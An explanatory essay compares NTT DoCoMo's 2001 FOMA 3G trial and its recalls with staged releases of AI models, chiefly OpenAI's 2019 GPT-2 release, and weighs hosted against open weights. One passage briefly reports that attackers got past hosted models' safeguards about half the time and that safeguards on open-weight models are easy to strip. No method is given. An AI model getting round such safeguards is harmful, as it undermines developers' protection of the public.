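# Staged Release to Early Adopters: DoCoMo's 2001 3G Launch as a Precedent for Limited Deployment of Frontier AI

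## What a staged release is, and how AI developers came to use it

A staged release makes a product available in steps, with a chance to stop between steps. Each step can add users, places or features or, with artificial intelligence (AI), release a larger model. The Japanese carrier NTT DoCoMo released its third-generation (3G) phone service this way in 2001, with a four-month trial for selected users before the general launch. AI developers now release many of their strongest models in a similar way. Whether the phone launch is a good precedent for AI releases depends more on what a company can observe during each step and take back afterwards than on the steps themselves.

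### Hosted models, open weights and recall

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. What it has learned is stored in a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable in existence when it is released. Models lose that status quickly. GPT-2, a text generator from the company OpenAI, was a frontier model in 2019. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a model of its class from scratch at around $20.

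The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls or contracts for, and users send requests to the model there. The developer can therefore record use, close accounts, change what the model refuses, or restore an earlier version (a rollback). A developer that publishes open weights gives up all of these abilities, because anyone can download the weights and run copies on computers the developer doesn't control.

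The choice also affects safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model more easily than those of a hosted one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Hosted models are not secure either. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. But the host keeps the ability to notice an attack and respond to it.

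A recall withdraws a product already in use, whether the maker chooses to do so or a government orders it. Recalling a phone usually requires the owner to do something, such as bring the handset to a shop. A developer can withdraw a hosted model by cutting off access itself, but it can't withdraw open weights, because the copies belong to other people.

### Why a company admits only some users at first

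A company may stage a release to find faults before the product reaches everybody, to keep any fault from hurting more than a few people, or to give others time to prepare, such as security teams who need to patch their systems or officials who need to decide on rules. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives learning about misuse and giving society time to adapt as reasons for iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing systems one after another and learning from how people use them. It adds that OpenAI might limit a riskier model to trusted users or constrained settings.

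These purposes can conflict. Suppose a fault affects each user independently with probability *p*, and *n* people take part in a trial. The chance that it affects at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected number affected is *np*. If *p* is one in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. A trial with 30,000 users has about a 95% chance, but the fault will affect three of them on average. So a trial small enough to keep rare faults from hurting anyone will probably also miss them. A company can partly address this by admitting users who deliberately look for faults, or by limiting what the product can do so that each fault does less harm.

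A company can look for a product's faults in secret, but people outside the company need to know about the product to prepare for it, so preparation requires publicity.

Lessons from one release are also useful only if the next product resembles the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made this point in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ a lot from the old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them. That objection is weaker when a small group of testers gets access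 before the public does.

Companies can hold a product back in three ways, which are easy to confuse because companies often combine them. An experimental label, such as "trial", "preview" or "beta", warns users that the product is unfinished. A cap on users restricts who has access, and a limit on features restricts what those users can do. A company can also use each one alone, for example by putting "beta" on a service open to everyone, switching on a new function for one customer in a hundred without telling them, or selling an unlabelled product to everybody with the riskiest function left out.

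Someone who reads a label may check the product's output more carefully and report what goes wrong. But the label doesn't help people who never see it, such as someone who receives a fraudulent email that another person wrote with the model's help. Only the cap and the limit on features reduce exposure to harms of that sort.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The first well-known staged release of an AI model was that of GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI at first refused to release. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It could continue a passage in a matching style for a page or more, but only about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes made factual errors, such as describing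 fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It therefore published a much smaller version with a technical paper and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. According to Nolan, a few news outlets got limited access to a demonstration. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

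In its February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but gave no schedule for releasing larger models. OpenAI revised its position in May and began to speak of a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported that August. From then on, it planned to release larger models to the public one at a time and give selected partners early access to the largest ones so they could study them. In the terms above, OpenAI limited capability for the public and capped the number of users for the full model.

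| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model published | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a baseline for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detection model, and a card describing GPT-2's biases and other issues |

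(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

Four research organisations studied the larger models during the summer. Cornell University examined whether readers would believe the models' text. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism looked at what extremists could do with the models, and the University of Oregon tested them for bias. The University of Texas at Austin investigated whether software could still recognise a model's output after further training on a specialised subject.

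In August, OpenAI reported that in one group of readers in Cornell's research, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples from the model's output to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the figure reflects the model combined with human selection more than the model alone. In the same post, which announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

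In November OpenAI had readers' credibility scores for three of the model sizes. Out of ten, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase of 0.19 as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is sound, but only because the 774-million model was already public. Measured from the 355-million model, the increase is 0.84. Policy writers now use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to that from what already exists. When a model is released in stages that can't be undone, the marginal risk of each stage can look small without anyone ever deciding whether the total is acceptable.

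OpenAI had less success with detecting generated text. In August it estimated that a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too low for use without human judgement and other evidence. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine writing, screening a million genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help researchers, and acknowledged that it would also help people who wanted to evade detection.

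The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generating synthetic propaganda for each ideology. But OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. This is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted model, because OpenAI could not see what people did with their downloaded copies. It had to rely on public discussion, partners' findings and what it had called in May "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses".

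### Replication, and steps that nobody could take back

OpenAI knew from the beginning that others could replicate GPT-2. In February it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to gain some time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, some of which cooperated. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, and also held back its large versions for a while.

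In August 2019, when OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 but not the full model, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica in *OpenGPT-2*. The two students had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted the code for Grover, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that OpenAI's strategy worked only if replication was hard, and that it plainly was not. They also thought that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. People were still downloading their dataset almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

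After that, holding back the full GPT-2 protected very little. OpenAI noted in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

Even without the replica, OpenAI could stop later releases but not undo earlier ones, because each step put weights on other people's computers. If a partner had discovered in September that criminals were making good use of the 774-million-parameter model released in August, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but the August model would have remained available. Staging was still better than publishing everything in February, provided that the small models gave some warning of what the large one would do.

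Hosting a model during the early steps avoids this problem only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Developers who intend to publish weights therefore have to do most of the testing beforehand. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assessed how well they would resist tampering. On one set of biological-risk questions, the larger model scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers tie each release to concrete safety tests and defer it when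 a model fails them.

People still disagree about whether the caution over GPT-2 was justified. In 2019 some researchers called it a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In 2025 OpenAI described its approach as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left the company, disagreed. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps.

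The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. The fears in them are about spam, fake news and impersonation, and the reasons for each step are about replication, credibility and detection. But he makes the process sound more planned than it was in February. It is harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since OpenAI could not see most of the use. Willison quotes Jack Clark, another member of the 2019 team, who later drew the more modest lesson that a forecaster can be right about what will happen and still be badly wrong about when.

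OpenAI changed its method with the next generation of models. In June 2020 it began to give developers and researchers access through an interface while the models ran on its own computers, so that it could watch how people used them. It found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. The strongest models are now mostly hosted, and their developers no longer publish weights in stages as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Open-weight models are an estimated six months to a year behind.

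### Questions for each case

A phone network, a chatbot and a set of downloadable numbers have little in common as products. The following questions make their releases comparable:

1. Who was admitted? This determines how many people a fault could reach, and whether the early users resembled the later ones.
2. What were they told? A user who knows that a product is unfinished can decide what to trust it with.
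3. What could the operator observe? A company can learn only from faults that it sees or that somebody reports.
4. What went wrong? The faults that appear after the limited step matter here as much as those that appear during it.
5. What could be undone? A company may be able to withdraw a product and still have no way to reverse what people have already done with it.

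## DoCoMo's trial of its new phone network, April to September 2001

### What 3G offered, and why DoCoMo wanted it first

NTT DoCoMo was Japan's largest mobile carrier in 2001. By the end of June, its i-mode service for e-mail and simple web pages on phones had 24.7 million subscribers, according to *Recent Developments in 3G in Japan* (Nakamura, 2001), a set of slides from the company's European subsidiary. The underlying second-generation (2G) network was slow, carrying 9.6 kilobits per second over a circuit (a channel held open for one user) and up to 28.8 as packets (small blocks of data sent as needed).

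The new service was branded FOMA, for "Freedom Of Mobile multimedia Access". It offered packet data at up to 384 kilobits per second for downloads and 64 for uploads, plus a 64-kilobit circuit for video calls. Existing i-mode phones ran at 9.6 kilobits per second. *次世代iモードサービス*, by 山口 (Yamaguchi) in DoCoMo's technical journal, put the gain for i-mode users at 40 times for downloads and about seven times for uploads. Compared with the 28.8-kilobit service, downloads were only about 13 times faster.

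DoCoMo needed a new source of growth. The Japanese mobile phone market had peaked, the radio frequencies for ordinary phones were nearly full, and the company had put 1.8 trillion yen into foreign carriers since 1998 in the hope of building a global network, as The Japan Times reported in August 2001. It planned to launch 3G before anyone else so that it could lead the technology's development worldwide. Manx Telecom, a small carrier on the Isle of Man, was also competing to be first.

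### The announcement of 26 April

DoCoMo had promised a full commercial launch at the end of May, and in March it told visitors to a German trade fair that the launch was still on schedule. On 26 April its president, Keiji Tachikawa, moved the full launch to 1 October. Until then, 4,000 people in the Tokyo area would use the network, starting on 30 May, the original launch date.

Tachikawa gave his reasons at the announcement, as RCR Wireless' *NTT DoCoMo insists 3G service still on track* reported. Engineers had found software bugs in the handsets, the switches and the controllers for wireless data. The international standard had also changed, and DoCoMo had to modify its system to match. The company had recently suffered embarrassing failures with i-mode too, whose central servers went down more than 40 times in 2000.

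The worst of those failures involved phones that DoCoMo had already sold. Early in 2001 it found a fault in a new i-mode phone, the P503i, after selling 230,000 of them. The phone switched itself off at some websites and could lose its owner's stored numbers and e-mail addresses, according to The Irish Times' *NTT DoCoMo recalls faulty 'i-appli' phones*. In the same week DoCoMo said it would replace about 100,000 phones of four other models. In July, during the 3G trial, the P503i series had another fault. Amaha (2001) reported in *Snag hits DoCoMo handsets* that about 100,000 of the phones needed repair because they could not receive calls in certain places.

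Nikkei Communications' *DoCoMo의「FOMA」서비스 연기의 진상* (2001), a Korean translation of a Japanese trade press article, traced the i-mode recalls to the development schedule. Phones were gaining functions while manufacturers had less time to develop each model, so bug checks were incomplete when the phones went on sale. The problem would be worse with FOMA handsets, which had functions such as video calling that no 2G phone had. In February an employee of one manufacturer complained that staff might miss the May date even if they worked through their holidays. At the end of April Shiro Tsuda, a DoCoMo managing director, acknowledged that both handsets and exchanges still had software faults.

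Handsets were also scarce. Gregson's *DoCoMo plans 3G launch* (2001) reported that DoCoMo had chosen 11 manufacturers, but only NEC and Matsushita supplied devices for the trial. According to an analyst quoted in RCR Wireless' *DoCoMo delays 3G launch to fall* (2001), Matsushita had said it could use more time to meet its production goals. So DoCoMo would probably have had few customers in May even if the software had worked, and the shortage forced part of its caution.

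The delay cost little money. DoCoMo kept its target of only 150,000 3G customers by March 2002, and an analyst at J.P. Morgan put the lost sales at about 6 billion yen. He thought the greater danger was that people would conclude DoCoMo lacked the technical competence to meet its deadlines. Another analyst, Kelly Quinn of Aberdeen Group, said DoCoMo must have known of the possible delay well before April and wondered why it had waited until a month before the planned launch to say so.

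### Who got a phone, and on what terms

DoCoMo opened applications on 10 May and planned to choose participants by lottery. Just over a week later it had 147,000 applications, according to *Docomo Overwhelmed by Requests for 3G Trial Service* (Downes, 2001). It then raised the number of places to 4,500. Some later reports give 5,000, but the device counts add up to 4,500.

According to RCR Wireless' *People clamor to take part in DoCoMo trial*, about 104,000 individuals applied for what became 2,000 places, and 43,000 companies applied for 2,500. An individual therefore had about a 2% chance of getting a place, and a company about 6%. This fitted DoCoMo's plan to sell 3G to business customers first.

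DoCoMo's mix of devices differed even more from what people wanted:

| Device | Maker and model | Number in the trial | Share of applicants who asked for it | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard phone | NEC N2001 | 1,400 | Less than a third | 30 May |
| Videophone | Matsushita P2101V | 1,200 | 60% | 25 June |
| Data card for laptops | Matsushita P2401 | 1,900 | 10% | 30 May |

If these shares apply to all 147,000 applicants, about 74 people wanted each videophone and about eight wanted each data card.

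More than three quarters of the individual applicants were men, and 80% were under 40, while about half of Japan's population was female and about half was 40 or older. These figures describe applicants, but a lottery among them would have produced a similar group of participants. Young men who compete for a new gadget probably tolerate more problems than other customers would and may be better at describing them, but they are less useful for finding out whether older people can use the menus.

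The split between devices also made rare handset faults harder to find. By the formula in the previous section, a fault that affects one phone in 1,000 has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once among 4,500 phones. Among 1,400 phones of a single model, the chance is about 75% for the same fault and only about 13% for a fault that affects one phone in 10,000.

Participants borrowed the devices for free and paid no monthly fee, but they paid for calls and data. In return, they had to answer questionnaires and suggest improvements. The service covered only Tokyo's 23 central wards, and coverage was unreliable in some of them.

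Voice calls cost the same as on 2G, and video calls about 1.8 times as much. Packet data cost 0.05 yen per 128 bytes, a sixth of the i-mode price. At the i-mode price, a one-minute film clip would have cost several thousand yen, according to The Japan Times' *DoCoMo's 3G service delay raises more questions* (2001). Because the new network could deliver packets 40 times as fast, a minute of downloading at full speed still came to about 1,125 yen, compared with about 170 yen on i-mode. Gregson put the price of one music file at 1,200 yen. Some users complained about the cost.

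Charging for use made the trial more realistic, because people who pay for calls use a phone roughly as customers would. But it also discouraged the heavy downloading that DoCoMo had built the network to carry, so DoCoMo probably learned less about how the network would handle that load.

### A test that was also a commercial service

In English, DoCoMo called the trial an "introductory service", whose purpose was to assess the system and collect customers' feedback before October. In slides for a Japanese audience in June, the company called it 試験サービス ("test service").

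Tachikawa wanted the trial to count as the launch. In April he denied that he was postponing anything and described two phases, "introduction" and "expansion". Nikkei Communications reported that DoCoMo applied to the telecommunications ministry the same day to delay the start of the service. At the opening ceremony on 30 May, he told about 80 industry executives that history would prove 30 May to be the launch date. He said that the service was commercial because users paid for it and that it was "not a fake", according to IT World Canada's *3G debuts as NTT DoCoMo launches public trials*.

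DoCoMo billed users for calls during the trial, and it would have had difficulty arguing that it had met its May deadline if those calls had been free. IT World Canada's *NTT DoCoMo*, a look back at the trial after the October launch, also linked the billing to the deadline. DoCoMo itself later stopped using Tachikawa's date. In *3G FOMA Subscribers Exceed 40 Million* (2007), the company counted six years from the service's launch in October 2001.

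DoCoMo presented the trial to investors and rivals as a finished launch, but to its users as a test. The description given to users seems more accurate, since they had agreed to report problems and knew that DoCoMo might recall or replace their handsets. The ambiguity mattered less than it might have, because DoCoMo capped the number of users whatever it called the service.

### Faults in the first weeks

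The first fault appeared before the trial began. On 25 May DoCoMo announced that a software problem would delay the videophones, the devices most applicants wanted. At the ceremony five days later, Tachikawa was due to give one to Masahiko Inokuchi, an executive at the construction company Takenaka, but handed him a gift-wrapped empty box instead. DoCoMo distributed the videophones between 25 and 30 June, 700 to individuals and 500 to companies, according to CIOL's *DoCoMo 3G videophones set for delayed debut* (2001).

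On 31 May, the second day of the trial, users stopped receiving e-mail at 6 p.m., and DoCoMo did not restore it until 12:30 p.m. the next day. The fault was in a device that routed each message to either a 3G phone or an ordinary one. It also affected i-mode, which then had 23 million subscribers, as reported in The Japan Times' *Errors plague new DoCoMo service* (2001).

DoCoMo said the outage had nothing to do with 3G technology and blamed the computers that handled e-mail. The radio network was not at fault, but the device had to sort messages between two kinds of phone only because the trial had introduced a second kind. DoCoMo had capped the trial at 4,500 people, but a fault where the trial connected to the existing service affected about 5,000 times as many. A cap on users limits the harm from a fault only if the new system is separate from the systems everyone else depends on.

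The remaining early complaints were about calls and batteries. Yukio Nakano, who had a standard phone, said a little over a week into the trial that about half his calls failed to connect or cut off. He liked the sound quality when calls worked, but said he could not use the phone for an important business call. His figure was one user's estimate, but others also reported phones that lost the network inside the service area, dropped calls, or froze until they were switched off and on again. In May, Tech Monitor had already described freezing as the main concern about the prototypes.

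Nakano had to recharge his phone every day, and a full battery ran low after just four e-mails. Japanese customers were used to phones that lasted a week or more on standby. After the first week, a DoCoMo official said there had been no major mishaps and that the glitches had little to do with the core technology, according to The Irish Times' *Japanese 3G phone launched*.

The videophones arrived after DoCoMo had fixed some of the worst connection problems, but their users still complained. Takeshi Ando, who produced online entertainment software, told reporters that his battery didn't last a day and that the connection kept breaking. He also found the phone too big. It was 35 millimetres thick, almost a centimetre more than a P503i, according to Computerworld's *User says DoCoMo's 3G video phone could be smarter*, and at 150 grams it weighed at least 50 grams more than most 2G phones. "It's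 just a toy," he said. His main objection, which no repair to the network could fix, was that he saw no new use for 3G in the trial, only existing services running somewhat faster.

DoCoMo ran the network, so it could detect some of these failures itself, for example by counting calls that did not connect. It relied on users to report others, such as a frozen screen or a phone too bulky for a pocket. Users also talked to journalists, and the investment bank UBS Warburg had one of the handsets in its office, so outsiders could judge the service without relying on DoCoMo's account.

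### The replacement of all 1,400 standard phones

In mid-June, about two weeks after handing out the N2001 handsets, DoCoMo said it would replace all of them. Its spokesman Takumi Suzuki said, "We are replacing handsets to improve their function, not because of technical problems." The new version would, for example, connect to a personal computer. Amaha, reporting for Reuters, called the move "effectively a recall".

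Suzuki's denial is hard to accept in full. DoCoMo admitted that users had complained of dead batteries, dropped calls and freezing, and said only that the upgrade was the main reason for replacing the handsets. Gregson later described the mid-July replacement as an attempt to fix the dropped calls and freezing. DoCoMo probably added a function and repaired faults in the same new handset. It also had a motive for playing down the repairs, with reports that week that it was planning to list its shares in New York.

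The phones were easier to replace than those in the recalls earlier that year. DoCoMo had lent them to 1,400 people in one city and knew who had each one. The faulty P503i had gone to 230,000 paying customers, some of whom could lose data that a new phone would not restore. At the October shop price of 42,800 yen, 1,400 trial phones would have cost about 60 million yen, or half a million US dollars. Kate Lye, an analyst at UBS Warburg, expected little effect on earnings. She found the handset poor and thought the whole purpose of the trial was to improve it.

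### The survey, and 448 problems

At the end of July DoCoMo published a survey of its trial users. Most said they were satisfied with the service, Gregson reported. But 47% called the quality of connections poor, and 53% said interruptions were more frequent than on conventional phones.

Tachikawa put the connection rate at 90%, compared with 98% for 2G phones, so call attempts failed about five times as often on 3G. The rate was still far better than Nakano's one call in two, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Nakano included calls that cut off partway through, and he was describing one phone in the places where he happened to use it.

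Some users had stopped using their phones. Kazunori Hagiwara, a market researcher who had been thrilled to win a place, told The Japan Times after two months that his phone was "next to useless" and lay idle. He had hoped to receive about 100 e-mails a day on it and take it on business trips. This is a weakness of trials that depend on volunteers, because users who give up also stop finding faults, leaving fewer active testers than the official number of participants.

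DoCoMo's engineers responded to the connection problem by building more base stations, the antenna sites that link phones to the network. They had 214 in August and hoped to add 71 by 1 October, an increase of a third. Suzuki told The Japan Times that DoCoMo would not start the full service without correcting the problem.

The trial exposed the battery problem within days, but four months was too short to solve it. 3G phones used more electricity than 2G ones, and a longer battery life required better chips, which DoCoMo could not produce without the handset makers. A senior executive responsible for the network said this was "not a matter of months but a matter of a year". Yamaguchi likewise did not expect phones as small as the existing i-mode models until around 2003.

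DoCoMo also counted faults in the network. Gregson reported on 1 September that it had found 328 since 30 May and fixed 235. IT World Canada's *NTT DoCoMo launches commercial 3G service* reports that the total had reached 448 by the beginning of September, and that a spokesman, Norio Hasegawa, said engineers had resolved all of them by the launch.

If both counts are right, DoCoMo found another 120 faults after the first count and had to fix 213 before the launch, almost as many as it had fixed up to then. That is possible, since engineers often clear a list quickly as a deadline approaches. But DoCoMo's word is the only evidence that it had fixed everything, and the totals don't show how serious the faults were. They also cover only the network, so they leave out problems with the phones, such as batteries that ran flat in a day.

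Users did not find all the faults. Once a week, Tsuda's engineers ran a load test, putting extra traffic on the network to see what would break. Some faults appear only when many people use a system at once, and 4,500 people spread over central Tokyo would never produce the traffic of 150,000. The formula for rare faults assumes that each user meets a fault independently of the others, so it does not apply to these faults. A load test can imitate the volume of traffic but not everything that a large and varied group of customers will do.

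### The decision to open the service

On 3 September Tachikawa confirmed the launch for 1 October, saying that DoCoMo had improved reception. The company left out three services for video clips, video and music because they weren't ready, according to The Japan Times' *Oct. 1 set for 3G launch* (2001). Trial users had been given a video-on-demand service, but DoCoMo removed it for the launch so that it and the handset makers could work on its faults. DoCoMo could lift the cap on users while offering fewer features than in the trial because calls and basic data did not depend on the video services.

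The ministry had a formal part in both decisions. In April, DoCoMo applied to it to delay the start. Tech Monitor (2001) reported that in September the company applied to the minister for permission to launch the full service and notified the ministry of its prices. But the press at the time reported that DoCoMo itself had chosen to run a trial, set its size and judged that the network was ready. Tachikawa presented the trial as a lesson from the company's own recalls and did not mention a government order.

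DoCoMo ended the introductory service on 30 September. It kept the October launch date it had set in April, although the battery problem remained and its engineers were still finding faults in the network a month earlier.

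## After the October launch: a recall, slow sales and an early standard

### The launch in Tokyo

DoCoMo opened FOMA to all customers on 1 October 2001, without a ceremony. IT World Canada attributed the quiet start to caution, since the company still had few phones and little content to offer. After the trial, DoCoMo dropped its cap on users but continued the staged release one region at a time. According to its annual report for the year to March 2002, service first covered a radius of about 30 kilometres around central Tokyo. DoCoMo added Osaka, Nagoya, Kyoto and Kobe in December and other cities, such as Sapporo and Fukuoka, in April 2002.

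Customers now had to buy their phones. The standard phone cost 42,800 yen (about $358), the videophone 62,800 yen and the data card 22,800 yen. New 2G i-mode phones generally sold for 20,000 to 30,000 yen. DoCoMo sold 4,000 devices on the first day (1,600 standard phones, 1,600 videophones and 800 data cards), according to RTÉ's *Good run on world's first 3G mobile phone service*.

Gregson reported in *FOMA launches with mixed evaluation* that 10,400 people had signed up by 17 October. A DoCoMo spokeswoman told IT World Canada that the figure for the whole first month was 10,300. The two numbers can't both be exact, but together they suggest that sales almost stopped after the first two weeks. A salesperson at Bic Camera, a large electronics retailer, told Gregson that demand had faded and blamed high prices and a limited network. DoCoMo needed an average of 25,000 new customers a month to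 reach its target of 150,000 by the end of March.

Those who did sign up met faults that the trial had already exposed. Connections still dropped, batteries ran down quickly, and phones often failed to pass a call from one base station to the next. Gregson mainly blamed the network. DoCoMo had about 530 3G base stations in the service area, compared with 1,900 for 2G, even though 3G needed more stations because it used a higher frequency. In August DoCoMo had promised to fix the connection problem before the launch. In October Tachikawa said that nobody could provide a perfect service with completely new technology from the beginning.

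In November DoCoMo added i-motion, the video-clip service it had left out of the launch.

### Why DoCoMo did not wait longer

DoCoMo had already missed its May deadline, and interest in 3G was declining worldwide. IT World Canada judged that another delay would have severely damaged the credibility of both FOMA and the company.

DoCoMo also wanted to launch before Manx Telecom, British Telecommunications' subsidiary on the Isle of Man. Manx had planned to start at the end of May, so DoCoMo's postponement in April briefly put Manx ahead. Manx then postponed its own launch by at least three months, to late summer or early autumn, because phones from the Japanese manufacturer NEC lost their connection when a caller moved into a new cell (the area that one base station serves), according to The Irish Times' *BT delays first 3G launch as mobiles fail*. Manx's new date was just before DoCoMo's,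 so Manx could easily have launched first if DoCoMo had delayed again.

Both companies depended on NEC, which eWeek's *Cell Phone Problems Delay 3G Launches* described as the only company that could then provide both network equipment and handsets. Manx treated lost connections between cells as a reason to postpone, while DoCoMo launched with a similar symptom. DoCoMo's problem may have had a different cause, since Gregson attributed it to the network.

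Technical problems eventually forced Manx to concede the race. It did start a service, but in *Mobile telephone for the Manx Telecom 3G Project*, the Science Museum in London, which owns one of the handsets, describes the 2001 project as a trial.

As the first operator of W-CDMA, the radio technology behind FOMA, DoCoMo could expect a major say in how the technology developed, according to *DOes this COmpany need to make MOre write-offs?*, an article on the company's foreign investments. Nobuhiro Sawaki, a JP Morgan analyst, thought an early start would give DoCoMo an advantage if it also found distinctive uses for the network. Yasumasa Gota of Merrill Lynch thought it was more important for DoCoMo to look after its 2G users, and meaningless to judge FOMA so soon.

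The decision to launch was defensible, because customers would notice a dropped call or a flat battery at once and could go back to a 2G phone. But the timing depended heavily on a date DoCoMo had set in April, before it had any results from the trial.

### The November recall, and a mistake in later accounts

In late November, less than two months after the launch, DoCoMo recalled a new phone, the NEC N2002, which had been on sale for a week. About 1,500 of the phones had a software fault that could delete data when their owners opened certain websites, according to Computerworld's *DoCoMo to recall 3G handsets*. Gregson's *FOMA experiences technical glitch* explained that the way some sites were built triggered the fault, and that the phone could lose stored e-mail, application data, settings and call records. DoCoMo stopped sales and began exchanging phones on 1 December, but an exchange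 did not restore deleted mail.

In June 2001, before the commercial launch, DoCoMo announced that it would replace its 1,400 trial phones, which were an earlier NEC model, the N2001. In November, after the launch, it recalled about 1,500 N2002s that it had sold to customers. A common account, found on Wikipedia, merges these events and says that DoCoMo had recalled 1,500 handsets by the end of June, before the launch. The Irish Examiner's *NTT DoCoMo admits 3G handset glitch* mentioned both events at the time of the second, and DoCoMo's annual report dates the recall to November 2001.

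DoCoMo may have encouraged some of the confusion. In June it denied that it was replacing the 1,400 trial phones because of technical problems. In November it told Computerworld that NEC had not had a phone recalled earlier that year, which was true only if the trial phones did not count.

Customers were the first to encounter the data-loss fault, in the N2002. The trial could not have tested that phone, which reached the shops almost two months after the trial ended. This order of events matters for judging the trial, because the merged account wrongly credits the trial with exposing a serious fault that DoCoMo dealt with before the public could buy a phone.

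A small trial of the N2002 would have been a better precaution than laboratory tests. Those tests might have caught the fault, but engineers could not try all of the independent i-mode sites, which already numbered almost 46,000 in June. About 1,500 owners browsing normally for a week were enough to reveal the fault. They were in effect trial users, but they had paid for their phones and nobody had told them they were testing anything.

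Slow sales also kept the recall small. When DoCoMo found a similar data-loss fault in its P503i phones earlier that year, it had already sold about 150 times as many of them as of the recalled 3G phones.

Later models brought new faults of their own:

- DoCoMo suspended sales of the T2101V after about 1,640 units because the phone sometimes missed calls and messages while its screen was in energy-saving mode, according to RCR Wireless' *DoCoMo finds software glitch in FOMA handset*. Owners could avoid the problem by turning the mode off, at the cost of battery life.
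- In May 2003 two models from different manufacturers made errors when dividing numbers with eight or more zeros in a row. NEC had supplied Matsushita with the software believed to be at fault, as The Japan Times' *Defect found in FOMA cell phones* (2003) reported. Calls still worked, so DoCoMo offered free repairs on request and did not recall the phones.

The 2001 trial told DoCoMo a good deal about its network, which stayed in place, but much less about handsets, which manufacturers kept replacing.

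### Subscribers against targets

DoCoMo missed its first three annual targets. Its 3G service had about 30,000 customers after three months, according to Tech Monitor, and 89,000 at the end of March 2002. It passed 300,000 on 28 March 2003 and one million on 30 September 2003, according to NTT DoCoMo's *DoCoMo FOMA Subscribers Top 1 Million* (2003). It passed four million on 31 May 2004, two months after reaching three million (NTT DoCoMo, 2004).

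| End of March | Target | Actual subscribers | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 150,000 | 89,000 | 59% |
| 2003 | 1.38 million | about 300,000 | 22% |
| 2004 | 6 million | about 3 million | 50% |

DoCoMo built the network roughly on schedule. In October 2000, NTT DoCoMo USA (2000) presented a plan to cover 60% of Japan's population by March 2002 and 97% by March 2004. Coverage reached about 60% in April 2002 and 96% by October 2003. The planned capital cost was about 1 trillion yen, or $8.4 billion at the exchange rate that Taipei Times (2001) used. DoCoMo spent this money ahead of demand, and most of its customers stayed on 2G for two years.

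Coverage of 60% was still poor for a phone. Outside the 3G area, a FOMA customer needed a second handset for the old network, and DoCoMo did not plan to let people switch between the two phones under one number until July 2002. FOMA phones were also expensive, and their batteries remained weak.

By 2002, customers paid between 0.02 and 0.2 yen per packet of data, depending on their plan. The highest rate was four times what testers had paid in the trial. It was still lower than i-mode's rate, but the increase made the trial a less reliable guide to how much data customers would use.

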